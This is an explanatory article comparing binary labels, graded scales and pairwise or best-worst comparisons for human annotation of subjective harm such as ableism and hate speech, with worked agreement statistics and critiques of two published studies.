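# Binary labels, graded scores and pairwise comparisons in human annotation of subjective harm

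## What are annotators asked when they label harm by score, by comparison or by yes or no?

In human annotation of harm, people called annotators (or raters, in some sources) read texts or the outputs of an AI system and record how harmful they find them. Each annotator answers a question that a researcher has written. Often the question is about subjective harm, such as hatefulness, offensiveness or ableism, on which informed people can disagree without anyone being wrong. The researcher can ask for a yes or no about one item, a position on a scale, or the more harmful of two items. This choice affects how long the work takes, how much annotators agree and how much of their judgement the data records.

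Suppose a newspaper reports that a company has appointed a manager who uses a wheelchair, and a reader comments, "Good for her, but I hope someone else is doing the real work." The comment contains no slur. Some people will hear contempt in it, and others will hear a clumsy joke about managers in general.

To get a binary label, the researcher asks "Is this comment ableist?" Five annotators might answer yes, yes, yes, no, no. The vote share, the proportion who said yes, is then 0.6, and a majority vote reduces it to the single label "ableist". To get a graded score, the researcher asks "How ableist is this comment, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely)?" The same people might answer 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0, which gives a median of 2 and a mean of 1.6. A pairwise comparison needs a second comment, perhaps "Disabled people have no business running anything", and the question "Which of these two is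 more ableist?" All five might choose the second. Their answers leave open whether the first comment is ableist at all. They give only an order, and the researcher needs many pairs, and a statistical model to combine them, before each comment has a score. (In best-worst scaling, a relative of this scheme, the annotator picks the most and the least harmful item from a small set, usually four.)

Published questions look much like these. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), annotators rated comments on a four-point scale, with toxicity defined as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" language likely to drive people out of a discussion. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) describes a dataset with five ratings per comment, on a scale from "Not at all toxic" to "Extremely toxic". The median rating was "Not at all toxic" for 53% of comments and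 "Extremely toxic" for only 1%. The binary question also has a variant. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) contrasts forcing annotators to choose one answer with letting them mark every answer they find reasonable, so that someone torn over the wheelchair comment can mark both yes and no.

One use of such labels in AI evaluation is to measure a failure rate, the share of a system's outputs that count as harmful. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) put 500 prompts about risks to children to seven leading language models and found failure rates from 2% to 58%. Failure rates can also be used to rank systems, as can direct comparisons of their outputs. The project used all three forms of question. A panel of 30 parents first marked responses as acceptable or unacceptable, then chose the better of two responses to the same prompt, with ties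 allowed. The researchers used these judgements to calibrate a panel of three AI judges. This panel scores each response from 1 to 5, and a cut-off converts the score into a yes-or-no verdict. That format suits their purpose because they wanted to know how often a model fails, not how badly.

Developers also use human labels to train classifiers that detect harm, to reward or penalise a model during its training, and to check automated judges. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), two of the authors labelled 200 responses as safe or unsafe without seeing the verdicts of the AI judge, which had called 100 of them unsafe. The judge matched the human labels on 93% of the responses. The humans counted 112 unsafe responses, so the 14 mismatches must be 13 harmful responses that the judge passed and one harmless response that it flagged, an imbalance that the agreement rate alone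 does not show.

### Severity and threshold

Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, offer a simple model of how annotators judge an item before answering. The annotator notices features of the item (a patronising tone, a swear word, the group it targets), gives each a weight, and adds them up. The sum, θ (theta), is the severity that this annotator perceives. Other annotators weigh the features differently and get different values. In this model, the item's own severity is the average of θ over the whole population of annotators, which nobody can observe directly.

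The annotator still has to turn θ into an answer. For a binary label, the annotator says yes if θ exceeds a personal threshold, τ (tau). A graded score has several cut points. On a scale from 0 to 4, the annotator gives at least a 1 if θ passes the first cut, at least a 2 if it passes the second, and so on. For a comparison, the annotator perceives θ for both items and picks the item with the larger value. This requires no threshold, but the annotator cannot reliably tell the two values apart if they are very close.

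Suppose Ana and Ben both perceive the harm in the wheelchair comment as 5 on a hidden 10-point scale. Ana's threshold for saying yes is 4 and Ben's is 6, so she says yes and he says no, even though they perceive the same harm. If they compare it with a second comment that both perceive as 8, they will agree on which is worse. They can also both say yes to a comment they perceive very differently, such as one that Ana perceives as 9 and Ben as 6.5.

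Graded scores have the same problem. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, similarly model scores as steps along perceived severity, and warn that some people use only the ends of a scale while others keep to a few points. On a five-point scale, each annotator has their own four cut points between scores, so one person's 2 may be another's 3.

Vote shares inherit the ambiguity. Let perceptions of an item scatter normally around its severity V with standard deviation p, and let thresholds scatter normally around an average T with standard deviation t, as Narimanzadeh and colleagues assume in their simulations. The expected vote share is then

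Φ((V − T) / √(p² + t²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take an item half a unit more severe than the average threshold. If the combined spread √(p² + t²) is a quarter of a unit, about 98% of annotators say yes. With a spread of one unit 69% do, and with a spread of two units 60%. The item has not changed. A vote share of 60% can therefore mean a comment barely over the line for people with similar standards, or a clearly worse comment in front of people whose standards lie far apart.

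The model rests on two strong assumptions, that harm varies along a single scale and that the average perception is worth measuring. If half the annotators took the wheelchair comment as a compliment and half as an insult, the average would fall between the two readings and match no annotator's view.

### Why annotators disagree

In this model, two annotators can give different yes-or-no answers for three reasons. They may have different ideas of what counts as harm, which means different weights and so a different θ. They may have the same idea but different thresholds. Or one of them may not have been paying attention.

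DICES is a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations, each with safety labels from 123 people. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that some of these annotators marked a response as unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing a harmful request. Experts rated such responses safe in the reference labels, but these annotators had a defensible view of what a safe answer requires. Others marked conversations as unsafe when only the user had behaved badly, though the instructions were to judge the chatbot. They had misread the task, so these labels are errors. Experts can also differ over what a safe answer requires. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes disagreement among experts on the safety of mental-health AI to their different normative frameworks.

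Signal detection theory, the study of how people decide whether a faint signal is present, offers an older description of differences in threshold. *Defining and Detecting Toxicity on Social Media* (2021) applies it to toxicity. Toxic and harmless posts overlap in how toxic they appear, so annotators need a criterion for where to draw the line, and this criterion varies with culture. Because harmless posts far outnumber toxic ones, lowering the criterion slightly can produce many false alarms.

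For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. When discussing inattention, the interviewees blamed fatigue and shortcuts, such as scanning for keywords, more often than cheating. Narimanzadeh and colleagues address the extreme case, the "spammer" who answers at random.

Comparisons remove only the differences in annotators' thresholds for harm. Two annotators who disagree about whether a patronising tone is harmful will also put some pairs in opposite orders, and a spammer will spoil comparisons as readily as yes-or-no answers. To separate random error from settled opinion, researchers can ask the same annotator the same question again later, since a settled opinion should produce the same answer and a random error usually will not. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of only 56 papers that report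 such a check, among more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics.

### The annotator's own view or a rule

Whatever form the question takes, the researcher has to decide whose standard the answer should express. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive annotation, which asks annotators for their own views, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply someone else's rule. Descriptive labels work like a survey of beliefs, while prescriptive labels suit a company that wants its systems to follow one content policy. In terms of the model, a prescriptive guideline is meant to give all annotators the same weights and the same threshold.

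Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group was asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", and any two of its annotators gave the same label 73.9% of the time on average. The prescriptive group was asked "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and had detailed guidelines. Its agreement was 93.7%. A control group that had the prescriptive question and a short definition, but no guidelines, reached 72.5%. The change of wording therefore did not raise agreement, and nearly all of the gain came from the guidelines. Because agreement differed this much among groups that all gave binary labels, anyone who compares a binary study with a graded one has to check first whether the annotators had similar instructions.

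A rubric does not guarantee agreement, however. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) studied Instagram comments that five annotators each rated on a four-level scale from "not cyberbullying" to "severe", using a prescriptive rubric and examples. They analysed 9,553 comments that at least three annotators called cyberbullying and for which one severity level got the most votes. All five annotators chose the same level for only 4.1% of these comments. It is hard to tell how much of the contrast with Röttger and colleagues comes from the finer scale, because the rubric, the annotators and the selection of comments also differed.

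### How to measure agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. With more than two annotators, it is the share of annotator pairs whose labels match. Five annotators who split three to two, as they did over the wheelchair comment, form ten pairs. Four of those pairs match, so agreement is 40% even though 60% of the annotators chose the majority label.

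Percent agreement misleads when one label is rare. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, describes a text of over 19,000 words and symbols in which about 200 belong to the category that annotators have to find. If two people each marked a completely different 200, they would still agree on 98% of the text. Researchers therefore correct for chance, with coefficients of the form

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

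The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the level that chance would produce, and negative below that.

A small example from Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, has two observers, Meg and Owen, who sort ten items into two classes. If one class is "harmful", their labels fall out like this:

| | Owen: harmful | Owen: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meg: harmful | 1 | 1 | 2 |
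| Meg: not harmful | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 |

They agree on six of the ten items, so observed agreement is 0.6. Cohen's kappa calculates expected agreement from how often each person uses each label. Meg says "harmful" 20% of the time and Owen 40%, so by chance they would both say it on 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 of the items, and both say "not harmful" on 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Expected agreement is 0.56, and kappa is (0.6 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or 0.09, which is barely above chance.

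Different thresholds don't fully explain the disagreement in the table. Owen marked more items as harmful than Meg did, so Owen seems to have the lower threshold. If that were the only difference, Owen would have marked both of the items Meg marked, but Owen marked only one of them.

Fleiss' kappa, which works for any number of annotators, pools everyone's labels before it estimates chance agreement. Six of the 20 labels are "harmful", so expected agreement is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58 and kappa is 0.05. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). It corrects for small samples, which brings it to 0.095 for Meg and Owen. It also allows for missing answers and for distances between labels, so on a graded scale a 3 against a 4 counts as less disagreement than a 0 against a 4. In another of Krippendorff's examples, with four observers and five values, alpha for the same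 labels is 0.743 if every mismatch counts the same, 0.815 if the values are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as numbers.

Similar percentages of agreement can produce very different coefficients. When a second parent relabelled responses to 30 of the child-safety prompts, Krishna-Kumar and colleagues found 78% agreement and a kappa of 0.525. Röttger and colleagues' descriptive group had 73.9% agreement but a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.20, while their group with guidelines had a kappa of 0.78. By the formula above, expected agreement was about 54% for the parents and 67% for the descriptive group, so the descriptive group had less room to do better than chance. The coefficient also depends on which items are included. Bisharat and colleagues report an alpha of 0.32 on the four-level scale for all 106,618 comments in their collection, most of them plainly harmless, but only 0.09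 on the same scale for the 9,553 cyberbullying comments.

Computational linguists commonly accept agreement coefficients above 0.8 as reliable, according to Artstein, and somewhat lower ones in some circumstances. That convention presupposes a correct answer for annotators to converge on. With prescriptive labels, a low kappa is a reason to repair the guidelines or retrain the annotators. Röttger and colleagues argue that with descriptive labels it can at best measure how subjective the task is, not the quality of the data. A high kappa can also be misleading, because annotators may all misunderstand a rule in the same way. Oesterling and colleagues mention a policy against "offensive language" that doesn't specify whether a teacher may quote some. Annotators who all assumed that quotation was forbidden would agree perfectly, but they would all be wrong if the policy was meant to allow it.

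## What did studies that tried all three schemes find?

Two studies had people label hateful language using all three schemes, and they reached opposite conclusions. In *From Granular Grief to Binary Belief*, Rizvi, Morales-Flores and colleagues (2025) worked with six annotators on language about autistic people and settled on a binary label. In *Annotating Hate Speech*, Poletto, Basile and colleagues (2019) paid an online crowd to label Italian tweets and favoured best-worst scaling. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams judged success by different measures.

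### Six annotators and six rounds

Rizvi and colleagues wanted to know why annotators disagree about anti-autistic language and whether a better labelling scheme would help. An autistic researcher led the study. The annotators were a specialist in detecting hate speech and five graduate students at American universities. One of the six also took part in the analysis, and four were neurodivergent. All six read guidelines on autism and ableism before they started.

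The sentences came from a pool of 11,596 that the researchers had collected from Twitter and Reddit by searching for "autism", "autistic" and a slur for people with intellectual disabilities. Each round used a new random set so that remembering earlier answers could not increase agreement. After each round, the group discussed the sentences it had disagreed on, without seeing any agreement scores, and the researchers revised the labels in response.

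| Round | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | not ableist; implicitly ableist; explicitly ableist |
| 2 | the same three, plus "unrelated" |
| 3 | not ableist; implicitly or explicitly ableist; implicitly or explicitly anti-autistic; unrelated |
| 4 | anti-autistic; not anti-autistic; unrelated |
| 5 | answers to fixed questions, which a hidden rule turned into a score from −1 to 3 |
| 6 | the more ableist of two sentences |

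In round 1, "explicit" meant slurs, violent language or harmful stereotypes, and "implicit" covered all other ableism, including descriptions of autism as a disease. The annotators then asked for a category for sentences unrelated to disability, such as a complaint about a missed webinar, and round 2 added one. Round 3 separated hostility towards autistic people from ableism in general. Round 4 dropped both that distinction and the one between implicit and explicit.

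In round 5, annotators answered a series of questions about each sentence instead of choosing a label. A rule they could not see started at 0 and converted their answers into a score. A score of −1 meant the sentence was unrelated or needed more context, 0 meant it was not ableist, and 3 meant it was explicitly anti-autistic. Implicit ableism, and ableism not aimed at autistic people, fell between 0 and 3. The fixed questions took all annotators through the same steps, whereas in earlier rounds some had tried to work out who was speaking, others had searched for slurs, and others had asked how the sentence would affect autistic people.

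In round 6, annotators saw pairs of sentences in random order and chose the more ableist sentence in each pair. Afterwards they met online for a co-design session. They relabelled the round 4 sentences alone, then with a partner and then with a different partner, and the pairs designed their own labels. The exercises included choosing a label, using the scoring rule and ordering sentences on a virtual whiteboard.

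Agreement started at about −0.3 in round 1, which is worse than chance. It rose to about 0.2 in round 2 and changed little in round 3. It ended at a level the researchers call moderate, which usually means a kappa between about 0.4 and 0.6. Of the techniques in the last three rounds, the binary scale gave the highest agreement and comparisons the lowest.

Comparisons also took twice as long as labels on a scale in the co-design session, because the annotators had to read two sentences and weigh one against the other. The time per sentence was therefore about the same, although a single comparison doesn't give either sentence a label.

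The annotators' preferences changed during the study. When they worked alone in the first three rounds, they wanted more labels because they expected narrow, well-defined categories to be easier to apply than broad ones. When they worked as a group, they stopped using those categories. In round 3, half of them had marked certain sentences as ableist but not anti-autistic. When the group relabelled these sentences together, it used only "explicitly anti-autistic". The annotators also felt less confident about calling a sentence "not ableist" in front of the others, so they chose "unrelated" instead. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025), a dissertation that includes the same study as a chapter, even describes the group's two classes as "anti-autistic" and "unrelated". At the end of the session, the annotators agreed to use a binary label and to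 count every sentence that needs more context as not anti-autistic.

Some of that preference may be social. It is awkward to tell colleagues, some of them neurodivergent, that a sentence about autistic people is harmless, and a scheme with fewer distinctions gives people fewer occasions to disagree publicly. The group's choice is therefore good evidence of which scheme is comfortable to use, but weaker evidence of which one best records the annotators' views.

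Rizvi and colleagues warn against oversimplifying. Under the binary scheme, annotators label a sentence "not anti-autistic" if it seems implicitly ableist but they cannot make out its tone. When an autistic person reclaims a slur, an annotator who doesn't know who is speaking may mark the sentence as anti-autistic. A moderation system trained on such labels would let veiled hostility through and censor autistic people's own conversations. The researchers add that if most annotators are not autistic, a majority vote will favour their view over that of the autistic minority. They leave open whether autistic people outside the study would want to keep the distinction between implicit and explicit ableism that the study's annotators gave up.

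### Did the binary label raise agreement?

The largest reported rise in agreement, from −0.3 to 0.2, came when the researchers added an "unrelated" label, although the study's title suggests that agreement improved steadily as the labels became simpler. Without that option in round 1, each annotator had to decide alone what to do with a sentence about a webinar, and a missing category like this can cause as much disagreement as an unnecessary one.

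The researchers also converted all the results to "anti-autistic" or "not anti-autistic" before comparing them, which was sensible because merging categories can change kappa by itself. The −0.3 in round 1 is therefore already a binary figure. Even with "implicit" and "explicit" combined, the annotators agreed less than chance would predict on whether a sentence was ableist. They had trouble with the basic concept at that stage, so using fewer labels would not have solved the problem.

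Several other things changed along with the labels. By round 4, the annotators had discussed three sets of difficult sentences, the researchers had rewritten the definitions, and the question had narrowed from ableism in general to hostility towards one group. In round 4 the researchers also introduced a glossary that the annotators could extend. Any of these changes could have raised agreement, and the study had no comparison group that kept the old labels while everything else changed. In their abstract, Rizvi and colleagues credit the improvement to group discussion and annotator feedback, which fits the study's design better than crediting the binary label.

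The rounds also don't match the three schemes neatly. The finer labels in rounds 1 to 3 mostly separate kinds of ableism, by how openly a sentence expresses it and whom it targets, and do not measure severity. The claim that vaccines cause autism contains no slur, but the researchers point out that it does lasting damage. Only the hidden scoring in round 5 resembles a graded score, and that score still depends on explicitness and target. Round 4, which seems to be the "binary scale" in the results, offered "unrelated" as a third answer.

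The poor result for comparisons is harder to dismiss, because they came last, when practice should have helped the annotators most. But two features of the design worked against comparisons. Round 6 asked which sentence was more *ableist*, the broad concept that the annotators had struggled with and that round 4 had abandoned. Many pairs also probably contained no ableism. If 90% of sentences are harmless, as in the dataset that Rizvi's group built later, then 81% of random pairs consist of two harmless sentences, and choosing between them is close to guessing. It is also unclear what the agreement figure for comparisons measures. The researchers converted these results to a binary classification like all the others, but they give no rule for turning "the first is worse than the second" into a yes or no about either sentence.

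Rizvi and colleagues also do not report how many sentences each round contained. If all six annotators had labelled every sentence, a pooled coefficient such as Fleiss' kappa could not fall below −0.2, the value it takes when the annotators split three to three on every sentence. The −0.3 therefore probably comes from pairs of annotators or a smaller group, and one unusual annotator could shift it considerably.

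### What happened when the scheme went into use

The later dataset, *AUTALIC* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2024), contains 2,400 Reddit sentences about autism. The researchers recruited nine undergraduates, trained them in an orientation session and had three of them label each sentence. Annotators saw the sentence with those before and after it and answered the question "Is the sentence in green anti-autistic?" They could press a key to answer yes, no or "needs more context", or to go back and change an earlier label. Much of this design addresses complaints from the earlier study, where over half of the difficult sentences lacked context and annotators wanted to revise their answers. The researchers then merged "needs more context" with "no", measured agreement on the resulting binary labels and used the majority answer as the label in their analysis.

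Fleiss' kappa was 0.25, much closer to the value in round 2 of the earlier study than to the value at its end. The annotators had a nearly binary question, context and training, but did not reach the moderate agreement of the earlier small group. The comparison is rough, because the annotators and sentences were different and "ableist" was a rare answer (1,023 of 7,200). When one answer is that rare, chance agreement is about 76%, so a kappa of 0.25 corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 82%. Still, if the binary label had been the main reason agreement rose in the earlier study, kappa would probably have been higher here.

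Training seems to have mattered here as well. Annotators who finished their task soon after the orientation agreed more with the others than those who took longer, with a correlation of −0.64 between completion time and agreement. The paper's appendix also reports that in preliminary tests of different labelling schemes, annotators' agreement with *themselves* averaged −0.06, or about chance. Learning may account for some of this, since annotators in the six-person study changed their minds. After a discussion, one sentence that called autistic children's responses "atypical" went from implicitly to explicitly ableist. But if annotators cannot reproduce their own labels, a difference between two schemes in how much annotators agree with each other may be mostly noise.

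The AUTALIC counts also show what the majority vote removes. It left 242 sentences labelled as ableist, about 10% of the dataset. Even if all three annotators had answered "ableist" for each of these, that would account for only 726 of the 1,023 "ableist" answers. At least 297 other sentences, more than the number labelled ableist, must therefore have been labelled "not ableist" although one of the three annotators disagreed. The researchers published every individual answer with the dataset, so others can recover these objections, but not from the final labels alone.

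Choosing annotators with lived experience and asking them a simple question does not guarantee agreement either. Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, asked two autistic adults to give a binary label and a written reason for each of 100 randomly chosen AUTALIC sentences. Their labels differed on 52 sentences, about as many as if both had labeled at random. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on shared labels. Two people are too few to show how common such disagreement is among autistic adults.

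A larger group had similar difficulty with ableism in general. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), 110 participants across seven surveys read stories about people with different disabilities and marked ableism in them. Agreement on the markings was generally low, yet in five of the surveys more than half of the participants agreed that the story as a whole contained ableism. People can therefore agree that a story is ableist but disagree about which sentences are, and studies of single sentences, including the six-person one, collect only sentence-level judgements.

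### Four thousand Italian tweets

Poletto and colleagues avoided the biggest weakness of the six-round design by using the same items for every scheme. They took 4,000 Italian tweets that mentioned immigrants, Muslims or Roma and had paid contributors on the crowdsourcing platform Figure Eight label them three times. At least three contributors judged each item. The researchers labelled some items themselves and used these as test questions to screen out careless contributors.

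For the binary label, contributors decided whether a tweet contained hate speech. The instructions defined hate speech as inciting, promoting or justifying hatred, violence or intolerance towards one of the three groups, or demeaning, dehumanising or threatening it. The instructions also listed things that can look like hate speech but did not count as it, such as slurs and offensive expressions.

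The graded score used a lopsided scale, with +1 for a positive tweet, 0 for a neutral or unclear one, −1 for one that was negative but polite, −2 for an insulting or abusive one, and −3 for open incitement to hatred, violence or discrimination. The researchers kept terms such as "hateful" out of the instructions because they feared that contributors would apply them by intuition. Because contributors judged the tweet's stance and tone, the scale differs from the binary label in more than granularity. An abusive tweet could get a −2 without meeting the binary definition of hate speech.

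For best-worst scaling, contributors saw sets of four tweets and picked the most hateful and the least hateful in each. Each tweet appeared in four sets, alongside different tweets each time. Its score was the share of judgements in which contributors picked it as most hateful minus the share in which they picked it as least hateful, so scores could range from −1 to 1. With three contributors per set, a tweet is judged twelve times. If they pick it as most hateful six times and least hateful three times, its score is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25.

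The three schemes gave different results for the same tweets. On the binary label, about 16% were hate speech by majority vote. On the scale, about 27% were neutral or positive, half were negative but polite, 20% were abusive and 2.6% were open incitement. Since 84% were not hate speech and only 27% were neutral or positive, at least 57% were a "no" on the binary label and negative on the scale. The researchers give the example of a complaint that migrants always get a seat and never pay, which they count as "no" and as −1. The best-worst scores were more spread out than those from the scale and leaned slightly towards the hateful end.

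Contributors agreed most often on the binary label. The platform gives each item a confidence score, which measures agreement and gives more weight to contributors with a good record. About 70% of tweets had full confidence with the binary label, 25% with the scale and 40% with best-worst scaling. Poletto and colleagues caution that these figures are not directly comparable. A rough calculation shows that chance alone would produce different rates of agreement under each scheme. Three people who each said "yes" to a random 16% of tweets would agree unanimously on about 60% of tweets. Three people who picked at random from the four bands of the scale, in the proportions above, would do so on about 15%. Three people who each chose the most hateful of four tweets at random would make the same choice about 6% of the time. Compared with these baselines, the binary label's 70% is not much higher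 than chance, and the 40% for best-worst scaling looks the best of the three. The calculation shows that the raw percentages cannot be used to rank the schemes, but it is too crude to rank them itself because it ignores the weighting by contributors' records.

The binary task and the scale cost nearly the same in payments, but the scale took about twice as long. Best-worst scaling cost the most and took the longest. The researchers give no exact amounts and do not specify whether "time" means how long each contributor worked or how long the crowd took to finish the job, which also depends on how many people take it up. The difference matters because they conclude that contributors seemed to find the scale easier to use, which would be surprising if it doubled their working time.

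### The classifier results

The recommendation of best-worst scaling is based on a test with classifiers. Poletto and colleagues reasoned that better labels should make better training data. For each set of labels, they trained a support vector machine whose only input was which sequences of one to four words occurred in a tweet. They trained it on nine-tenths of the tweets and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every tenth had been used for testing.

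This classifier needs two classes, so the researchers converted the scores from the other two schemes into binary labels. They labelled a tweet hateful if its average rating on the scale was below a cut-off, or if its best-worst score was above a cut-off. They tried several cut-offs for each scheme.

The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of tweets flagged by the classifier that are labeled hateful and the share of tweets labeled hateful that the classifier flags. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for hateful tweets and the F1 for the rest.

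| Scheme | Cut-off | Tweets counted as hateful | F1 for hateful tweets | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary label | none | 635 | 0.354 | 0.627 |
| Five-point scale | −0.5 | 1,014 | 0.359 | 0.585 |
| Five-point scale | −1.0 | 409 | 0.250 | 0.594 |
| Five-point scale | −1.5 | 145 | 0.047 | 0.512 |
| Best-worst scaling | 0 | 1,782 | 0.599 | 0.644 |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.25 | 1,020 | 0.439 | 0.635 |
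| Best-worst scaling | 0.5 | 508 | 0.281 | 0.601 |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.75 | 153 | 0.060 | 0.518 |

The classifier trained on best-worst scaling labels had the highest macro F1, at 0.644, compared with 0.627 for the binary label and 0.594 for the scale. The researchers concluded that ranking produces better training material than rating. But they tested each classifier against labels from its own scheme, so a high score means that those labels are easy to predict from the words of a tweet, and predictable labels can still be wrong. If contributors had marked every tweet containing the word "terrorist" as hateful and no others, the classifier would have learned the rule almost perfectly even though the labels were terrible. A fair comparison would need one common set of test labels, and someone would have to choose which scheme to produce them with.

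The cut-offs also changed the proportion of hateful tweets, which strongly affects the F1 for that class. At a best-worst cut-off of 0, about 45% of the tweets count as hateful, so flagging 45% of tweets at random would give an F1 of 0.45. With the binary labels, random flagging at the matching rate would give only 0.16. The difference between these two baselines is larger than the difference between the two classifiers, 0.599 against 0.354. Macro F1 largely removes this advantage for random guessing, but a trained classifier still benefits from seeing almost three times as many hateful examples. The researchers suggest that having fewer hateful examples also explains why their results fall as the cut-off becomes stricter.

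It is fairer to compare rows in the table with similar numbers of hateful tweets. The rating scale with a cut-off of −0.5 and best-worst scaling with a cut-off of 0.25 both have just over 1,000, and their macro F1 scores are 0.585 and 0.635, which is some evidence for ranking over rating. The binary label has 635 hateful tweets, between two best-worst rows with 508 and 1,020. Linear interpolation between those rows gives best-worst scaling a score of about 0.61 at that size, slightly below the binary label's 0.627. The advantage of best-worst scaling over the binary label therefore disappears when the classes are of similar size. All these differences are small, and the table gives no margins of error.

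Some of the paper's numbers also seem inconsistent. The text says that a best-worst cut-off of 0 makes 40.5% of the tweets hateful and a cut-off of 0.5 makes 16.9% hateful, but the counts in the table give 44.7% and 12.7%. The scale results are more puzzling. If about 73% of the tweets fell into the scale's three negative bands, a cut-off of −0.5 should label roughly that many as hateful, but the table has 25%. The researchers may have drawn the bands differently from what the labels suggest, but until that is clear, the scale results deserve the least trust.

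Poletto and colleagues also conclude that contributors overuse "yes" on a binary question because they have no milder option. They note that the scale and best-worst scaling match the binary share of hateful tweets only when the cut-off is fairly lenient. This assumes that a stricter cut-off is correct, but the study doesn't establish where the cut-off belongs. The binary question also had its own definition of hate speech. Contributors may have been applying that definition when they said yes more often than a strict cut-off on a scale of politeness and abuse would allow.

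Researchers still cite the comparison, for instance in *Dealing with Annotator Disagreement* (2025), but its classifier results are now mainly of historical interest. A model that only uses short sequences of words misses much of what makes a sentence hateful, and the choice of model can matter far more than the choice of scheme. On AUTALIC's binary labels, a classifier based on word counts reached an F1 of 0.20, while BERT, a language model from 2018, reached 0.90 after training on the same dataset. That gap of 0.70 is far larger than the 0.017 between best-worst scaling and the binary label in the Italian study.

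### Why the two studies point in different directions

The studies rank the schemes similarly by raw agreement, with binary labels highest in both. The main difference is that comparisons had the lowest agreement in the American study, while the scale had the lowest in the Italian one. The studies give different advice because Rizvi and colleagues wanted annotators to give the same answer, while Poletto and colleagues wanted a dataset that a classifier could learn from.

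The two teams also used different kinds of comparison. The American annotators had to choose between two sentences even when both were harmless or nearly equal, and people tend to disagree about near-equal pairs. A set of four lets annotators skip some of these close calls. *Ruddit* (2021), which presents a dataset of Reddit comments scored for offensiveness, explains that picking the most and least offensive of four items settles five of the six possible pairs. If A is the most offensive and D the least, then A outranks B, C and D, and both B and C outrank D. Only the order of B and C stays open, so the annotator doesn't have to compare the two middle items, which are often the hardest to tell apart.

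The studies also used the answers differently. In the American study, each disagreement between two annotators lowered the agreement score. The Italian contributors often disagreed too, but the researchers combined about twelve judgements into one score per tweet before training, so individual mistakes and unusual opinions could partly cancel out. A scheme can produce a stable average even when individual annotators often disagree.

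Finally, the American annotators were a small group who trained together and discussed their disagreements over several rounds, while the Italian contributors were a crowd working separately from written instructions. If training and discussion bring people's thresholds closer together, a trained group has less to gain from comparisons than a crowd does. That would help explain the results, but neither study measured its annotators' thresholds.

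## Do binary labels raise agreement, or only appear to?

In both of those studies, annotators agreed most often when they gave binary labels. Part of that advantage comes from having fewer categories. If one annotator calls a comment "mild" and another calls it "severe", they disagree on a three-level scale, but they agree once a researcher merges the two levels into "harmful", even though neither has changed their mind. Higher agreement on binary labels can therefore mean that the yes-or-no question helped people judge alike, or only that it gave them fewer ways to differ.

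### One set of judgements, several kappas

Suppose Ana and Ben label 100 comments as none, mild or severe.

| | Ben: none | Ben: mild | Ben: severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: none | 50 | 8 | 2 | 60 |
| Ana: mild | 8 | 12 | 5 | 25 |
| Ana: severe | 2 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | 60 | 25 | 15 | 100 |

Two annotators each label the same 100 comments, and each uses the three available labels for 60, 25 and 15 of them. They give the same label to 70 comments. By chance, they would agree on a proportion of 0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.445, so Cohen's kappa is (0.70 − 0.445) / (1 − 0.445) = 0.46.

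To find out only whether a comment is harmful at all, a researcher can merge "mild" with "severe". Ana and Ben then agree on 80 comments, and kappa rises to 0.58. If the researcher cares only about the worst comments, "none" can be merged with "mild" instead. Ana and Ben then agree on 86 comments, but kappa falls to 0.45.

Another option is weighted kappa, which keeps all three levels and gives partial credit for near misses. With linear weights, a match gets full credit, a difference of one level gets half, and a pairing of "none" with "severe" gets nothing. Ana and Ben are one level apart on 26 comments, so their weighted agreement is 0.70 + 0.13 = 0.83, and their weighted kappa is 0.54.

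| Treatment of the labels | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels, exact matches only | 0.70 | 0.445 | 0.46 |
| None against mild or severe | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| None or mild against severe | 0.86 | 0.745 | 0.45 |
| Three levels, linear weights | 0.83 | 0.633 | 0.54 |

All four rows are accurate summaries of the same judgements by Ana and Ben. Merging categories can never lower percent agreement, because labels that matched before still match. Kappa can rise or fall, because merging also raises the agreement expected by chance.

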